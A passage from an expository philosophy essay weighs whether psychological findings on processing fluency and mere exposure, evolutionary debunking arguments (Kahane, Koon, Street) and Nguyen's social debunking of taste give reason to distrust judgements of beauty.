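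The feeling doesn't have to come from looking at something. Knight, Flavell and Mattys (2025), in *Sounds easy, looks nice*, asked people to press a key when a tone changed pitch, while they watched a shape move across a screen. Sometimes loud noise made the tone hard to hear. In three experiments with 40 to 50 people each, participants liked the shapes more when the listening task was easy, by 5 to 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant when the shapes stayed still, but a direct comparison didn't show that the effect differed between still and moving shapes.

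In an experiment reported in *Affective Priming Using Facial Expressions Modulates Liking for Abstract Art*, Flexas, Rosselló and colleagues (2013) found that people liked abstract paintings more after seeing a happy face and less after seeing a disgusted one. Happy faces had a similar effect even when they appeared so briefly that people showed no sign of having noticed them.

These effects are more worrying than the effects of injury. When a stroke gives us a reason to distrust one person's taste, we can rely on healthy people instead. But if a word or a sound can change healthy people's ratings without their realising why, we have some reason to distrust them too. We also can't easily correct for these influences, since we rarely know what made a particular picture easy to look at.

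How much we should distrust them depends on the size of the effects. Suppose someone would normally rate one shape at +40 and another at −20 on Knight's scale, which runs from −100 to +100. If an easier listening task adds 6 points to the second shape, their order won't change. But if the shapes would normally get +12 and +9, the same 6 points could reverse it. So we should be less confident about close comparisons, but we can still be confident that most people prefer Venice to a multi-storey car park.

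The effects also depend on what else people see. Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, showed people simple drawings that were either clear or covered in visual noise. When one group saw only clear drawings and another saw only noisy ones, the first group found their drawings easier to see but didn't like them more than the second group liked theirs. Clarity affected liking only in a second experiment, in which each person saw both kinds. Showing the drawings for four times as long did make people like them more, but it raised the average rating by only about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

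Reber and colleagues make a more ambitious claim that helps the sceptic more. They think symmetry, contrast and good form please us because they make things easier to perceive. If so, even the features that critics praise work the same way as the word "snow". Schwarz concludes that beauty is "neither in the object nor in the eye of the beholder" but comes from the experience of processing the object.

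Reber and colleagues define beauty as "a pleasurable subjective experience that is directed toward an object", and this definition already implies that beauty isn't in the object. Their evidence is about what causes the experience. Someone who thinks a symmetrical vase is beautiful because it has the power to please us can accept that it pleases us by being easy to see. They can also treat the effect of the word "snow" like the effect of yellow lighting on a white wall, as a reason to look again in better conditions.

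Ease can't be the whole explanation of beauty. A blank wall is very easy to look at, but few people find one beautiful. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, note that some studies find that people prefer things that are easy to process, while others suggest the opposite. They distinguish pleasure from interest as two sources of liking. Knight and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people liked shapes more when they were easy to see but found them more *interesting* when they were hard to see. Psychologists are still revising the theory, so premise 1 is a prediction about what they will eventually be able to explain. Most of the experiments are about mild preferences for desks, locks and dotted outlines, so we might not learn much from them about a painting that someone has loved for twenty years.

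### Did evolution shape our taste for reasons unconnected with beauty?

Evolution might explain why we enjoy certain things in the first place. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out a form of argument that philosophers have used against many beliefs about value. Applied to beauty, it has two premises:

1. *Causal premise*: our evolutionary history explains why we find the things we do beautiful.
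2. *Off-track premise*: evolution doesn't track the truth about beauty.
3. So we aren't justified in our beliefs about which things are beautiful.

A contrast with ordinary perception makes the second premise plausible. An ancestor who failed to see a cliff would probably have fallen off it, so evolution favoured people who could see where cliffs were. An ancestor who enjoyed looking at green valleys might have settled in one and had plenty of water and game, but these would have helped just as much if the valley had not been beautiful. So we seem about equally likely to have inherited this taste whether or not green valleys are beautiful, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.

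Koon imagines a case that makes such arguments seem compelling. Explorers meet aliens who refuse to enter certain regions of their planet. The aliens can't say what is wrong with these places except that they are forbidden, which they think is obvious. The explorers find large amounts of lead there and work out that the ground was once radioactive. Aliens who avoided it would have passed on fewer mutations, so the aliens evolved a strong feeling that they mustn't go in. The radioactivity is long gone. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn about this, they are no longer justified in believing that the regions are really forbidden.

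If the aliens had found these regions ugly instead, the explorers' discovery would be a good reason to doubt that the regions are ugly independently of the aliens. But the aliens could still truly say that the regions are ugly to creatures like them, and they would now know why.

Kahane makes the same point about debunking arguments in general. They assume that the facts about value don't depend on our attitudes, because otherwise there would be no independent facts for evolution to make us miss. Evolution helped to determine which things please us, so if beauty is the power to please suitable humans, it is no coincidence that we tend to find beautiful things beautiful. The argument is therefore a serious problem for robust realism but not for simple response-dependent theories. McDowell's theory is in between. If a thing can merit admiration that nobody gives it, we need some reason to think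 that evolution and education have made us good at recognising merit.

A robust realist could attack the causal premise instead. Biologists have suggested plausible evolutionary reasons for some tastes, such as those for landscapes and sexual partners, but art is harder to explain. In *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?*, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) say they thought for years that our interest in art was a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. They still think this explains a lot, but they have come to believe that some of our responses to art evolved because they helped to organise our minds.

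It doesn't matter much to the sceptic who is right about this because, as Kahane points out, if a tendency to value something arose as a by-product or by chance, we have even less reason to expect it to be accurate. How much of our taste evolution explains is more important. Taste in art varies so much between people and periods that evolution can't be the direct cause of all of it. Kahane thinks that if evolution has influenced some of our values more than others, we should reduce our confidence in each according to how much it was influenced, instead of giving up all of them. A sceptic could answer that culture, which explains much of the rest, has no obvious connection with real beauty either.

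Another possible reply is that some of our tastes track real features. A liking for lush valleys may be a fairly reliable guide to water, just as a dislike of bitter food helps us avoid some poisons. But tracking water isn't the same as tracking beauty. A realist would have to say that a valley is beautiful partly *because* creatures like us could flourish there. That is possible, but we can't support it by pointing out that lush valleys look beautiful, since the argument is about whether to trust how they look.

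*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* criticises the off-track premise in a different way. It argues that debunking arguments switch between a plausible but harmless reading of their central claim and a damaging but false one. Evolution plausibly didn't select people *for* recognising beauty, but this is harmless by itself, since evolution didn't select people for doing algebra either. It doesn't follow that our judgements have no connection with beauty at all, which would be much more damaging. However, we can explain how skills that evolved for other purposes enabled us to do algebra, and we can check the answers. Robust realists still need a similar explanation for beauty.

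If an evolutionary explanation is enough to debunk beauty, it might also debunk other beliefs and concerns. Kahane warns that evolution could explain our belief that pain is bad, our concern for our children and our belief that we have reason to look after ourselves. A sceptic who says that beauty is an illusion but that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks would need to explain why the argument applies to beauty and not to cruelty.

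This doesn't show that the argument is mistaken, since we can't reject a conclusion just because we dislike it. The philosopher Sharon Street responds to the argument by concluding that values depend on our attitudes. Richard Joyce thinks that moral claims are about facts independent of our attitudes, so he concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, although we might keep morality as a useful fiction. For beauty, Street's approach seems more attractive, because the survey by Cova and colleagues suggests that many people never thought beauty was independent of us.

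### Debunking other people's taste

In everyday life, people who try to debunk someone's taste usually blame society rather than evolution. Nguyen's *Debunking Taste* describes an argument between two characters, an Art Expert and an Art Populist. The Expert says the Populist loves superhero films only because big companies have trained people to enjoy whatever is easy to mass-produce. The Populist answers that the Expert likes difficult art only because it helps the upper classes recognise one another and keep everyone else out.

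Nguyen points out that the Populist could be making either of two criticisms. The Populist might accept that the Expert has good reason to love opera but deny that the Expert's taste is *superior*. Or the Populist might mean that the Expert's taste is *inaccurate*, because it developed to exclude people rather than to detect anything good. The Expert could accept the first criticism and go on enjoying opera much as before. The second is more troubling, and the Expert can make the same criticism of the Populist. Both could be right, in which case neither would have any reason to trust their own taste.

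But such arguments often fail to change what people enjoy. Nguyen describes a friend who believed her dislike of rap came from a racist upbringing, but could still hear it only as ugly and hostile. Nguyen calls this "phenomenal resistance". The persistence of a feeling doesn't show that it is accurate, since the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion also keep looking unequal after you measure them and find that they are equal.

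Nguyen's solution is to use debunking arguments against our dismissals instead of our loves. If someone was brought up to listen only to opera, this might be a poor reason to doubt that opera is beautiful, but it is a good reason to doubt their low opinion of rap. They may never have listened long enough to notice what is good about it, and because they dismissed it, they never will. Similarly, someone who has searched only one end of a beach with a metal detector can't conclude that there are no coins at the other end.

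Part of Nguyen's case is that people are more willing to gain new pleasures than to lose old ones. This is a good practical reason to explore, but it isn't evidence that our present loves are accurate. Nguyen easily gave up one such love. After learning how the diamond industry's advertising had linked its product with love and status, Nguyen stopped trusting the beauty of diamonds and decided not to waste money on a diamond ring.

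Processing fluency also makes it harder to judge the results of exploring. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that people came to like unfamiliar symbols more just by seeing them repeatedly. So if the opera lover listens to rap for a year and starts to enjoy it, they may have learned to hear what was good about it, or they may have got used to it.

We can sometimes tell whether familiarity alone explains what people like, because it should increase their liking for good and bad examples alike. Meskin, Phelan, Moore and Kieran tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013) by repeatedly showing students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful painter whom critics despise, and by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but this didn't happen with Millais. Familiarity alone can't explain the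 difference, so the students were probably responding to something in the paintings. The experiment can't show that they noticed a lack of beauty in the Kinkades, but the result is what we would expect if looking at a painting for longer sometimes helps people judge it better.
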